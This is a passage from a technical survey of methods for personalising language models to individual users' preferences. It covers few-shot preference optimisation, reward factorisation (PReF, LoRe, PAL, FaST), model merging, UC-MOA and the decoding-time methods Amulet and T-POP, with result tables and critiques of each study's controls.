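where C_u is the set of pairs in the prompt and m is the DPO margin given those pairs. The next step may use a user who makes the opposite choice on the same question. The model can predict both choices only by reading the pairs in the prompt, so over many users it learns how to infer a person's taste from a few examples. Machine-learning researchers call this meta-learning, because each user counts as a small learning problem and the model learns how to solve such problems quickly.

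A new user labels a few pairs of responses, and the model's weights stay fixed. Eight such labels can distinguish at most 2⁸ = 256 kinds of user, so the model has to infer the rest of the user's preferences from patterns learned in training.

Singh and colleagues mostly used IPO, a method related to DPO. When a user's choices are perfectly consistent, DPO keeps widening the gap in relative log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses, whereas IPO trains toward a fixed gap of 1/(2β), which is 5 when β = 0.1.

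In an optional step, the model writes a description of the user from the labelled pairs and then uses it to answer. Singh and colleagues trained this step by rewarding descriptions close to the true one. The true descriptions of the training users must therefore be known, which is easy to arrange when the users are simulated.

The method needs several choices from each of many users, and Singh and colleagues used language models to generate more than a million such choices. For their main task, answering general questions, they created 1,500 personas that varied in age, region and gender. Several models wrote responses from different viewpoints. For a question about learning to cook, one response might recommend videos and another a class. GPT-4o then chose between the responses on each persona's behalf.

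A persona's description often didn't determine which response the persona would prefer. GPT-4o then picked one at random and added a sentence to the description to justify the pick, so that later choices would be consistent with it. This reduced the uncertainty in GPT-4o's choices from 0.64 nats, close to the 0.69 of a coin toss, to 0.13, which is probably more consistent than real people would be.

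### What the simulated users add, and what the user's choices add

Training on a million synthetic preferences could improve a model's answers for everyone. We can estimate from Singh and colleagues' results how much of FSPO's gain comes from this general improvement. The table shows win rates against the base model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, on new questions from new simulated users. GPT-4o judged the answers, given the persona's description.

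| Method | Trained on the synthetic data | Information about the user | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with examples in the prompt | No | Labelled pairs | 63.2% |
| VPL | Yes | Labelled pairs | 67.3% |
| Pooled IPO | Yes | None | 72.4% |
| FSPO | Yes | Labelled pairs | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | Yes | Labelled pairs | 90.3% |
| Base model with the true description | No | Full description | 90.9% |

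Pooled IPO won 72.4% of comparisons with the base model without any information about the user, so most of FSPO's lead over the base model could come from the training data. Conditioning on the user's pairs added about ten points, and writing a description first added another eight. These gains are rough estimates, because the evaluation compared each method only with the base model. VPL did worse than pooled IPO here, its second unfavourable result.

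FSPO's ten-point advantage over pooled IPO also depended on having enough labelled pairs. Its win rate was 65.7% with one pair, 69.3% with two and 72.1% with four, all slightly below pooled IPO, and rose to 82.6% with eight.

The base model matched the best version of FSPO when given the user's true description, without any training on the synthetic preferences. The comparison favours the base model, because the judge used the same description, which Singh and colleagues had expanded until it determined which responses the user would choose. Few real users could describe themselves so completely.

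Another task, closer to creative work, was writing reviews of films, books and television programmes. The simulated users wanted reviews that were positive or negative, or concise or wordy. With eight examples, FSPO won 80.4% of comparisons with the base model, against 69.1% when the base model had the same examples in its prompt. For combinations absent from training, such as concise and negative, the figures were 73.6% and 59.1%. Singh and colleagues report no pooled IPO result for this task.

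### FSPO with 50 people

Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Participants first chose between two responses to each of nine questions, and FSPO used these choices as its examples. Next, for each of 11 new questions, they chose between FSPO's response and a baseline's without knowing which was which. They preferred FSPO to the base model 68.2% of the time and to a supervised model, trained to imitate responses from the synthetic dataset, 72.3% of the time.

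The researchers prompted the base model to write plain paragraphs of about 250 words, FSPO's average length, and made sure that both responses had the same number of viewpoints. Length and formatting therefore probably don't explain the result. The questions were requests for advice and recommendations, such as what to do at the weekend, not for stories or poems.

The study shows that a model trained entirely on simulated users can write answers that real people prefer, but not that they preferred them because the answers were personal. It didn't compare FSPO with pooled IPO, which had beaten the same base model 72.4% of the time with simulated users. If real people liked pooled IPO about as much, FSPO's win rate of 68.2% would be no evidence of personalisation. The win over the supervised model shows only that imitating the synthetic responses was not enough. A simple control would have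 been to show each participant a response that FSPO had written from someone else's nine choices.

Singh and colleagues report that on PRISM, which records real people's choices, FSPO predicted which of two responses a participant had preferred 82.8% of the time, against 61.7% for the pooled IPO baseline. They didn't test the quality of FSPO's responses on PRISM because they thought the participants' profiles contained too little information to judge new responses by. Li and colleagues had given GPT-4o the same profiles, along with some of each participant's other choices, to judge P-DPO.

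## A user's utility as weights on shared reward functions: PReF, LoRe and PAL

P-DPO and VPL describe each user by a vector whose entries have no fixed meaning, and a neural network works out how they should affect the response. Reward factorisation gives the entries a definite role. It learns a few reward functions from everyone's choices, then describes each user by how much weight they give to each function:

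r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 φ₁(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is the list of K scores that the shared functions give to response y, and w_u is user u's list of K weights. The weighted sum is the user's utility, and it replaces the single score in the Bradley-Terry model. The functions take a lot of data to learn, but they are learned from all users' choices. Only the weights are specific to each user, and there may be six or eight of them.

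Suppose there are two reward functions, clarity and creativity. Response A scores 0.9 on clarity and 0.2 on creativity, and response B scores 0.5 and 0.8.

| Weights on clarity and creativity | Utility of A | Utility of B | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user: (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.8 | A |
| Second user: (1, 3) | 1.5 | 2.9 | B |
| Average: (1.5, 2) | 1.75 | 2.35 | B |

A system that used the averaged weights would give B to both users. A pooled reward model would do the same. The first user picks B 45% of the time and the second 80%, so B wins 63% of their combined choices.

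### Learning the functions and the weights together

The main example of this approach is PReF, from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025). It is trained on preference pairs labelled by user. Training adjusts the shared reward functions φ and all the users' weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Because the formula multiplies φ by the weights and both are unknown, training can reach many different solutions, some of them poor, and the result depends heavily on the random starting point.

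PReF therefore starts with a rough estimate of the weights and the scores. It arranges the choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, then uses singular value decomposition to approximate this table as the product of two narrow ones, which provide the estimate. Ordinary training refines both the weights and the scores, with a penalty that keeps the weights small.

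Even perfect data wouldn't determine the functions uniquely. Doubling every score and halving every weight leaves the utilities unchanged. So does replacing clarity and creativity with their sum and their difference, if the weights are adjusted to match. The first user's weights become (1.5, 0.5), and A's utility is still 2.0. A learned function therefore needn't match a quality people have a name for. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe the main directions in which the learned scores varied, and it produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", close to the traits they had used to simulate the users.

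### Choosing questions for a new user

For a new user, PReF keeps φ fixed and estimates only the weights by logistic regression, which has a single best solution and takes little computation. One answer is not enough to estimate them well. If the first user chooses A over B, the estimate moves towards clarity and away from creativity, although this user likes both, and it takes answers on other pairs to correct it.

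PReF chooses each question to reduce its uncertainty about the weights. Let d be the difference between the two responses' scores, φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂). PReF looks for the pair with the largest value of

√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), where H = Σ_s p_s(1 − p_s) d_s d_sᵀ + μI

The sum runs over the questions the user has answered, p_s is the estimated probability of choosing the first response to question s, I is the identity matrix, and μ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. H measures how much the answers so far have revealed about each direction of taste.

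Suppose a user has answered eight questions in which the two responses differed by 1 in clarity and not at all in creativity. If every p_s is 0.5 and μ is 1, the clarity entry of H is 8 × 0.25 + 1 = 3 and the creativity entry is 1. Another clarity question would score 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 and a creativity question would score 1, so PReF would choose a creativity question next. It can also generate a suitable pair of responses by steering one towards the most uncertain direction and the other away from it. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

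### PReF against a pooled reward model

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with a reward model trained on the same choices but with one reward function for everyone. They call this baseline "Classic RLHF", although the comparison involved no reinforcement learning. They instead used each reward model to steer an existing language model as it wrote, or to pick the best of several responses.

All the users in these tests were simulated. In one test, GPT-4o played 84 users with two traits each, such as a taste for concise or humorous answers. In the other, it chose on behalf of PRISM's participants, based on their profiles. The participants' real choices weren't suitable because PReF needs many users to judge the same pairs, and each participant had judged different ones.

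PReF predicted a new user's choices better than the pooled model after five answers, and its AUC was 10 to 15% higher with fewer than ten. Its responses also had a higher win rate against the starting model's, by around 10% on PRISM and more than 25% with the 84 users. The pooled model had little to learn from those 84 users because they included every taste and its opposite, much like P-DPO's simulated users. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as many answers to match PReF.

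With five answers from each of these users, VPL scored 78% and PReF 77%. With 20 answers, VPL scored 80% and PReF 85%.

PReF also outperformed the instructions PRISM's participants had written for language models. Responses that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for PReF after five answers and 80.2% after ten. GPT-4o made the users' choices by reading profiles that included the same instructions, so these results are weak evidence for favouring revealed preferences over stated ones.

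### The 67% win rate over GPT-4o

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers (25, according to their appendix), all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. The reward functions came from the 84 simulated users. PReF estimated each volunteer's weights from 15 choices. Each volunteer then made 15 more choices between a default GPT-4o response and a personalised one. Volunteers chose the personalised response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some chose it almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent.

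Default GPT-4o is not personalised and was not trained on these preference data. It is a weaker baseline than DPO or a reward model trained on the same data, so the result doesn't show that PReF would beat either of them.

The result also doesn't show that the weights caused the preference. For each personalised response, GPT-4o rewrote its own answer in many styles, and PReF picked the rewrite that best matched the volunteer's weights. If most people prefer, say, a more engaging answer, a rewrite picked with average weights might have won just as often. The study lacks the same control as the FSPO study: rewrites picked with someone else's weights.

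### LoRe: mixtures on top of an existing reward model

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. To represent a user who dislikes creativity, it therefore needs a function that rewards the absence of creativity, whereas PReF could give creativity a negative weight. LoRe builds its functions from the 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent a response. It doesn't need the table of users and pairs, so it can learn from people who have all judged different responses.

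In one test, Bose and colleagues simulated users whose utilities were weighted sums of ten existing reward models, so LoRe's main assumption held exactly. When most users closely followed one of the ten reward models, LoRe predicted 93.8% of choices and a pooled Bradley-Terry model predicted 86.4%. When users' tastes were more mixed, and so more alike, LoRe predicted 96.0% and the pooled model 93.2%.

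LoRe scored 65.6% on real choices between Reddit summaries, compared with 60.0% for the pooled model, when trained on 100 pairs from each known labeller. It scored 71.0% on PRISM's real choices, compared with 62.5% for the pooled model, although the average participant supplied fewer than four training examples. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) extends LoRe by separating the preferences users share from those on which they differ.

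### PAL: ideal points and prototypes

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on the ideal point model, which psychologists have used since 1950. In this model, each person has a point in a space of possible responses and prefers responses closer to it. PAL learns the space from everyone's choices and treats each user's ideal point as a weighted average of K shared prototypes. As in LoRe, the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. In a second version, PAL-B, the ideal point also depends on the prompt. Bose and colleagues point out that PAL-B is a special case of LoRe's formula.

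The prototypes reduce the number of comparisons each user has to provide. For a simplified version of PAL, Chen and colleagues proved that this number grows with the number of prototypes instead of the much larger number of dimensions in the text representation. The proof requires many users, in proportion to the square of the number of dimensions.

PAL's main language test reused Li and colleagues' artificial labellers that judge summaries only by length. For known labellers, PAL correctly predicted 92.8% of choices, slightly more than P-DPO. For new labellers, it predicted 91.6%, while P-DPO and pooled DPO had scored about 55%.

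PAL's 36-point gain for new labellers comes mostly from having more information about them. It received ten choices from each new labeller, while P-DPO and DPO received none. Ten perfectly consistent choices are easily enough to tell whether someone prefers long or short summaries. There were also only two kinds of labeller, and PAL had two prototypes.

On real people's choices between generated images, PAL beat the previous best reward model by about two points. But it could do so even with a single prototype, which gives every user the same ideal, so personalisation can't explain the gain. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions to labellers removed most of the differences in taste from the data.

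### FaST: readable features and fewer than 100 answers

A developer who wants to show users their own weights needs functions that people can understand. FaST, from Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), in *FaST*, finds them by giving GPT-4o a whole questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, with several possible responses to each, and asking which features distinguish the responses. The method then works as follows:

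1. A small language model scores every response from 1 to 5 on each of 20 features, such as humour.
2. The user picks a favourite response to each question, and FaST fits one weight per feature to these choices.
3. A language model writes new responses, the user's weighted score ranks them, and the model trains on the ranking. This can use online DPO or simply imitate the best responses.

FaST does not learn from other users' choices, because its features come only from the questionnaire. Its utility is similar in form to one defined over qualities that developers name in advance, but FaST derives its list of qualities from the data.

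Thonet and colleagues compared FaST with the "separate" versions of DPO and reward-model RLHF, which are trained on the same user's choices. GPT-4o simulated ten fantasy characters choosing what to do in a game and eight users with different tastes in explanations. The table gives win rates against Llama 3.2 3B Instruct without further training, as judged by a language model.

| Method | Fantasy characters | Explanations |
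|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.9% | 75.8% |
| Reward model with PPO | 71.3% | 46.7% |
| Reward model, imitating the best responses | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| FaST with online DPO | 82.1% | 73.4% |
| FaST, imitating the best responses | 80.5% | 73.8% |

FaST had clearly the highest win rate for the fantasy characters, but plain DPO had the highest for explanations. FaST's advantage in predicting choices was more consistent. With 64 training questions per character, it correctly predicted 69.4% of new choices, compared with 63.9% for the better of two fully trained reward models. In the explanation task, with 50 questions per user, FaST predicted 75.3% and the better reward model 72.0%. Chance was 33% and 25%, because users chose among three or four responses.

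Explicit weights can also help find actions that suit a user better than the ones they were offered. One character, an aggressive half-orc called Grog, had to choose among actions that were mostly too polite for him. The judge rated how well actions suited him, giving the ones he chose an average of 2.87 out of 5 and FaST's new actions 3.30.

Building a reward model from interpretable parts need not make it less accurate, at least with simulated users. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), a reward model made of a few interpretable experts adapted better than its rivals to five simulated users, with 50 examples each. Two less interpretable mixture models got worse when they adapted.

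### Faster adaptation, and a rerun of LoRe

When a user has given only a few answers, the estimated weights depend heavily on their starting values. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) train these starting values with a method called Meta Reward Modeling. For one training user, the method adjusts the weights with a single step on a tenth of the user's choices and measures the error on the rest. It then changes the shared starting weights and reward functions to reduce that error, with extra emphasis on users who are hard to predict. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) instead estimates a probability distribution over a new user's weights.

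Cai and colleagues also reran the earlier methods on PRISM, and LoRe's advantage disappeared. The table shows how often each method predicted participants' real choices.

| Method | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 58.0% | 59.5% |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 62.5% | 64.4% |
| VPL | 61.4% | 64.3% |
| PAL | 64.9% | 61.5% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.0% |
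| Meta Reward Modeling | not tested | 64.9% |

Both teams used nearly the same number of participants and averaged over 20 random splits, so chance is unlikely to explain LoRe's eight-point fall, and the set-ups must have differed in some other way. On the Reddit summaries, even the existing reward model scored higher in the rerun (62.6%) than in the original (56.8%). The rerun's pooled model scored 67.8% on those summaries, more than LoRe had in its own paper, and LoRe beat it by only half a point.

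Meta Reward Modeling's gain over the pooled model on PRISM was also half a point, or 0.9 points with a newer underlying reward model. For the hardest tenth of participants it was right only 38% of the time, worse than guessing, though some of that is bad luck because each person had few test choices. A second reward function helped slightly, and adding more made little difference. PReF benefited from up to six on PRISM, but with simulated choices and 40 answers per user. Four real choices per person may be too few to reveal more than one or two dimensions of taste. Cai and colleagues tested only predictions, and better predictions don't guarantee better written responses.

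### Is a weighted sum enough?

A weighted sum can express a taste for a moderate amount of some quality if one of the reward functions is nonlinear in that quality. Suppose three storm descriptions have vividness 0, 0.5 and 1, and a reader likes the middle one best. If vividness is the only function, any weight either puts one of the extremes first or makes all three tie. Adding a second function equal to vividness squared, with weights of 1 and −1, gives utilities of 0, 0.25 and 0. The utility has to be linear only in the weights, so PReF's network could learn such a function if enough training users had tastes of this kind. FaST's feature list wouldn't normally contain such a function, while PAL's ideal points can represent moderate tastes without one.

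*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) used simulated students to measure how well a simple weighted sum can perform. One language model answered questions in six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs or worked examples. Another played 350 students, who arrived one after another with 24 questions each. For each question, the student chose between answers in two styles. On a scale where showing random pairs of styles scores 0 and always showing the two best answers scores 100, the best fixed weights for each student, found with hindsight, scored between 81 and 85. Part of the remaining gap came from inconsistency in the simulated choices, so no real system could score 100.

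### Do users' weights stay the same?

Each user has one set of weights for every occasion, but people may want different things from a poem and a work email. Suppose someone's weights on clarity and creativity are (1, 3) for poems and (3, 1) for emails. If the system learns the average, (2, 2), it scores response B above A by 2.6 to 2.2 for both tasks. This is wrong for emails, where the person's actual weights put A ahead by 2.9 to 2.3. Pooling one person's choices across tasks can therefore cause the same kind of error as pooling choices from different people.

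The reward functions take the prompt as input, so one of them could reward creativity only in poems. But such specialised functions add weights to estimate, which requires more answers from each user. In the tutoring experiment, the best fixed pair of styles for each student scored 66 to 76. The best fixed weights scored 81 to 85 because they could favour different styles for different questions.

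Changes in users' preferences over time are harder to study. Puech and colleagues assume that preferences stay fixed within a session, and Meta Reward Modeling assumes they stay fixed throughout. Cai and colleagues note that existing datasets mostly capture preferences at one moment, so researchers can't yet test how quickly a user's weights go out of date.

### Are earlier users a good guide to new ones?

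Shared reward functions can only reflect tastes that some training users had. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL fails for new users whose tastes lie outside the range of its prototypes. If the two prototypes represent preferences for clarity and for creativity, no mixture of them describes a user who cares only about brevity.

The training users' weights also have to differ in more than scale. Suppose two users have weights (2, 1) and (4, 2), and the system wrongly scores response B at 0.8 for clarity and 0.2 for creativity instead of 0.5 and 0.8. B's utility is still 1.8 for the first user and 3.6 for the second, so the system cannot detect the mistake from their choices. But it would give a new user with weights (1, 3) response A, by 1.5 to 1.4, when B should win by 2.9 to 1.5.

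*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) turns this idea into a condition on user diversity. Users' weights must cover every direction in which an error in the shared functions could change someone's best response. It is enough for the average of w_u w_uᵀ over users to have full rank, which means that every error affects at least one user's utility. With two functions, weights of (2, 1) and (1, 3) meet this test, but (2, 1) and (4, 2) don't. With six functions, the test requires at least six users with linearly independent weights.

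When the condition holds, a simple learner that always acts on its current best estimate loses only a limited amount of utility in total, however long it runs. When the condition fails, Kang proves that the worst-case loss for a broad class of learners grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions. The theorems assume the weighted-sum formula is correct and every user has a clear favourite response to each prompt. They also cover a fixed set of users, so learning about newcomers could be harder still.

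The tutoring experiment directly tested how well methods handle new students. Puech and colleagues' method, CODuel, uses completed sessions to estimate how weights vary across students, and starts each new student from that estimate. On students and topics not used in its design, it scored 44 to 48, compared with 27 to 30 when it learned each student's weights from scratch. Two other methods, which start everyone near the population average, scored 23 on one group of students, worse than learning from scratch.

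To protect newcomers who don't resemble earlier users, CODuel also relies on past sessions only while they improve its predictions of students' choices. In a numerical simulation where users' tastes had nothing in common, removing this check made losses 13% higher than they were when learning about each user separately. With the check, the difference was less than 1%.

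## Utilities over named qualities: Personalized Soups, UC-MOA and Amulet

PReF and LoRe learn reward functions from people's choices, and these functions needn't match qualities that anyone has a name for. Developers can instead name the qualities first, such as creativity, length and humour, and build a system that delivers different amounts of each. New users then only have to say what they want, or make a few choices that reveal it. But they can only ask for qualities on the developers' list, and a user may mean something different by "creative" than the developers do.

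### Merging one model per preference

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) named six preferences in three opposed pairs: text for a young schoolchild or for a PhD student, concise or very informative text, and a witty, friendly tone or an unfriendly one. Each simulated user had one preference from each pair, giving eight kinds of user. For each preference, GPT-4 chose between responses based on that preference alone. Jang and colleagues trained reward models on these choices, then used PPO to train a separate copy of the open model Tulu-7B for each preference.

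To serve a user who wants simple, concise and friendly text, the system averages the parameters of the three matching models:

θ_user = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

Here θ₁ is the list of numbers that defines the first model, and a larger w₁ moves the merged model towards simple text. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single one. With ten pairs of preferences, this approach needs 20 trained models, whereas training one for every combination would take 1,024. When Jang and colleagues added "sassy" and "sarcastic" to the list of styles, they had to train only two more models to serve 16 kinds of user.

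The table shows how often judges preferred the merged models' responses, leaving out ties.

| Opponent | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-7B without further training | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| Tulu-7B with the preferences in its prompt | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| One model trained on all eight combinations | 53.0% | 43.8% |

The RLHF baseline was a pooled model trained on GPT-4's judgements of which response was generally better. A 55% win rate over it is modest, and each figure has a margin of error of about five points or more because it comes from at most 400 comparisons.

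GPT-4 also preferred the prompted model to ordinary RLHF 62% of the time, so it rated adding a few words to the prompt as a bigger improvement on RLHF than merging. The human judges slightly preferred RLHF to prompting. Jang and colleagues also used the 50 test prompts to choose which saved version of each policy to keep, which may have favoured the trained models over the prompted one.

### What a weighted sum can't express

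A weighted sum of named qualities fixes how much of one quality makes up for a loss in another. If creativity and accuracy have equal weights, a gain of 0.2 in one always makes up for a loss of 0.2 in the other. Someone who asks for an article that is "creative, but never at the cost of accuracy" doesn't want any such fixed trade-off. Suppose they mean the most creative article with an accuracy of at least 0.8. The last column below gives their utility, which equals the creativity score if accuracy is at least 0.8 and −1 otherwise.

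| Draft | Accuracy | Creativity | Equal weights | Accuracy counts double | The user's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Lively | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Wild | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −1 |

The user wants the lively draft, but no positive weights rank it first. It beats the plain draft only if creativity has the larger weight, and it beats the wild draft only if accuracy has more than twice the weight of creativity, so it can't beat both. PReF could learn a reward function that contains the threshold, but a system whose only functions are "accuracy" and "creativity" has to combine them in some way other than a weighted sum.

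Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *UC-MOA*, do this with a library of non-linear utility functions, usually ten. Each is a small neural network g_i that takes a response's scores on the named qualities, z, and returns one number. Cheng and colleagues keep the networks' weights non-negative, so that a higher score on any quality never lowers the utility. They train the functions to be as different from each other as possible, by increasing

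μ · min_j E[(g_i(z) − g_j(z))²] + (1 − μ) · min_j E[(s_i − s_j)²]

where each minimum is over the other functions in the library, s_i is the slope of g_i between two random points, and μ balances the two terms. The first term rewards a function for giving different values from its nearest neighbour, and the second for rising in different places. Finally, they add 0.01 times the average of the scores to each function, so that every improvement counts for at least a little.

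The language model then learns which kind of response goes with which function:

1. Existing reward models score each response in a dataset on the named qualities.
2. Every utility function turns these scores into a utility, and the system converts this into a percentile among all responses in the dataset.
3. The system adds a marker to the prompt with the number of the function that gave the highest percentile.
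4. The language model trains to reproduce the response from the marked prompt.

Percentiles matter because the functions may use different scales. If a response scores 0.7 on function 3, higher than 60% of the dataset, and 0.5 on function 8, higher than 90%, it receives the marker for function 8. After this training, the model generates new responses, the system labels them the same way, and the model trains on the good ones.

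A new user can state how much each quality matters or rate a few example responses. If the user rates responses, the system picks the utility function whose outputs are closest to those ratings. If the user states weights, the system builds a target set of scores and picks the function that gives this target the highest value. This second rule compares raw outputs, so it could pick the same function for many different users just because that function tends to give high values.

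With the marker, the language model does not have to interpret numbers. Rewards-in-Context (RiC), the strongest earlier method in the comparison, puts target scores such as 0.8 for humour into the prompt, and language models often handle such numbers poorly. But each UC-MOA user is limited to one of the ten functions in the library. Cheng and colleagues built these to differ from one another, without using any data on what people want, so if a user has an accuracy threshold, any of the functions may or may not have a similar shape.

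### UC-MOA's results on humour

UC-MOA's experiments cover humour but not creativity. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on dialogue, with scores for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and on Reddit summaries. They compared UC-MOA with RiC, with Rewarded Soups, which merges models much as Personalized Soups does, and with multi-objective RLHF, which trains a separate policy for each set of weights. The baselines did not include DPO or RLHF with a single pooled reward.

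The UC-MOA paper tested six pairs of qualities and plotted the average scores each method could reach. For the same amount of one quality, UC-MOA generally achieved more of the second than the other methods did. With a library of linear functions, it still did fairly well but covered a narrower range, which is some evidence that the non-linear functions help. Training UC-MOA for ten preferences in dialogue took 11 GPU-hours, compared with 20 for RiC, 70 for Rewarded Soups and 727 for multi-objective RLHF.

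There is less evidence that the model follows the marker. Cheng and colleagues report only one case, in which they asked for the ninth function on the harmlessness and humour task. The responses averaged 0.68 on that function and between 0.49 and 0.58 on the other nine.

Twelve volunteers also compared UC-MOA with RiC on five prompts and preferred UC-MOA in 46 of 60 votes (77%). Cheng and colleagues report that this result would be very unlikely by chance, but their test treats the votes as 60 independent trials when there were only five pairs of responses. The prompts asked for humour, for example in an explanation of quantum computing for a 12-year-old, so the study measured which system was better at being funny and useful. It could not show whether UC-MOA adapts to people who want different things, because all the volunteers judged the same answers.

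### How Amulet turns an instruction into a utility

*Amulet* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) includes creativity among the named qualities. It uses no training or preference pairs. The user adds an instruction to the question, such as "Your answer should be creative as much as possible", and Amulet strengthens the instruction's effect on every token.

Before each token, the language model computes two probability distributions over possible next tokens. One, π_base, comes from the question alone, and the other, π₁, from the question plus the instruction. Amulet then improves π₁ over a number of rounds. In round t, the utility of a token a is

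u_t(a) = α[log π_t(a) − log π_base(a)]

where π_t is the current version of the distribution and α sets the strength. Tokens that the instruction has made more likely have positive utility. The formula has the same shape as DPO's implicit reward, but here the difference between the two distributions comes from a change in the prompt and not from training on choices.

A whole distribution π has the utility

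U_t(π) = Σ_a π(a) u_t(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₁)

which is the average utility of its tokens minus a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from π₁. Zhang and colleagues treat the choice of each token as an online learning problem, one in which a learner repeatedly revises a decision in the light of all feedback so far. The next version of the distribution maximises

Σ_{i≤t} U_i(π) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t)

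so it does well on the utilities of all rounds to date without moving too far from the previous version. The parameter η sets how large a step it may take. The solution has an exact formula:

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ exp([η Σ_{i≤t} u_i(a) + ληt · log π₁(a) + log π_t(a)] / (ληt + 1))

This makes the extra rounds cheap, since the language model itself runs only twice per token.

Suppose a description of a storm so far reads "The sea was". Without the instruction, the model gives "rough" a probability of 0.6 as the next word and "ravenous" 0.1. With it, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2, so the odds of "ravenous" against "rough" rise from 0.17 to 0.4. At Zhang and colleagues' settings (α = λ = 2 and η = 10), one round of Amulet raises the odds to 0.92, and 60 rounds raise them to about 23.

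With these settings the odds keep growing from round to round, so the number of rounds matters. Zhang and colleagues prove that Amulet converges to a fixed distribution, but the proof requires η(λ + 1) to be less than 1, and in their experiments it is 30. Their results were usually best after 40 to 80 rounds and then declined, probably because the utility only approximates what the user wants.

### Best in 15 of 16 creative tests

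Zhang and colleagues tested Amulet with four chat models and four sets of questions, which gives 16 experiments for each preference. The baselines were the unmodified model, the model with the instruction in its prompt, beam search and Linear Alignment. Beam search here keeps 16 candidate continuations and picks the most probable at the end. Linear Alignment is an earlier method that, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, also compares prompts with and without the instruction but makes a single linear adjustment. The reward model ArmoRM scored how well each answer followed the instruction. The table shows the average scores over the 16 experiments.

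| Preference | Unmodified model | Instruction in prompt | Linear Alignment | Amulet | Amulet scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 15 of 16 (93.8%) |
| Uplifting | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 13 of 16 (81.2%) |
| Concise | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Verbose | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 8 of 16 (50%) |

The 93.8% is the share of experiments in which Amulet had the highest average score, not the share of answers that anyone preferred. Much of the gain came from one model. On Llama 3.1 8B, Amulet's creative answers averaged 0.56 and Linear Alignment's 0.43, but on the other three models the average gap was about 0.03. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4o, Amulet's answers also usually beat those of each baseline, including the prompted model.

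The questions came from general question-answering datasets and weren't requests for stories or poems. One of the datasets, TruthfulQA, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Nobody checked whether the more creative answers were still true, so the experiments can't show whether Amulet would suit the user who wants creativity without any loss of accuracy.

Amplifying an instruction can also go too far. One of the examples chosen to illustrate Amulet is a verbose answer about travel scams that calls travellers "peripatetic individuals" and contains the non-existent word "unwavelmable". Amulet amplifies whatever the instruction changes, whether or not a reader would enjoy the result. It had the highest score in 15 of 16 experiments for making answers creative, and in just as many for making them sycophantic.

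### "Be creative" and one reader's idea of creative

Amulet's utility depends on the instruction and the text so far, but not on who typed the instruction. Two people who both write "be creative" get the same distribution of answers, even if one wants dense metaphor and the other wants a plainly told story with an unexpected narrator. The method pushes both users' answers towards words that the language model associates with "creative", which reflect the tastes behind its training data. In LiteraryTaste, readers agreed only slightly on which passages they preferred, so one meaning of "creative" is unlikely to suit everyone.

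People also differ in how much creativity they want. The instruction is to be as creative as possible, and the reward model gives higher scores to answers that follow it more fully. A reader who likes one striking image per page could find the highest-scoring answer excessive.

Zhang and colleagues note that creativity is subjective, so they left it out of their example answers, which are concise, verbose and sycophantic. Users can write a longer instruction for Amulet to amplify, but qualities such as voice or rhythm are hard to put into words.

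### Learning the wish from choices

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, replace the instruction with choices that the user makes while using the system. A small network, r, learns to score text for this user, and the language model stays frozen. To write an answer, T-POP looks at the most probable next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

π_base(v | text so far) + ω · r(text so far, v)

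where v is the candidate token and ω is the influence of the user's reward, normally 1. T-POP writes two answers to each question. One follows the current estimate of the user's taste, and the other also gets a bonus for trying things whose reward is uncertain. The user picks one, and the network retrains on all choices so far with the Bradley-Terry loss.

In principle, this could capture an idea of creativity that the user can't describe. But the user in the experiments was GPT-4o, told to prefer the more creative answer, so T-POP only had to infer the quality that Amulet's prompt named. For this preference, the table shows each method's ArmoRM score, then the share of comparisons with the unmodified model that it won, as judged by GPT-4o.

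| Model | Instruction in prompt | Linear Alignment | Amulet | T-POP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.33; 92.6% | 0.37; 97.0% | 0.40; 93.4% | 0.48; 99.4% |
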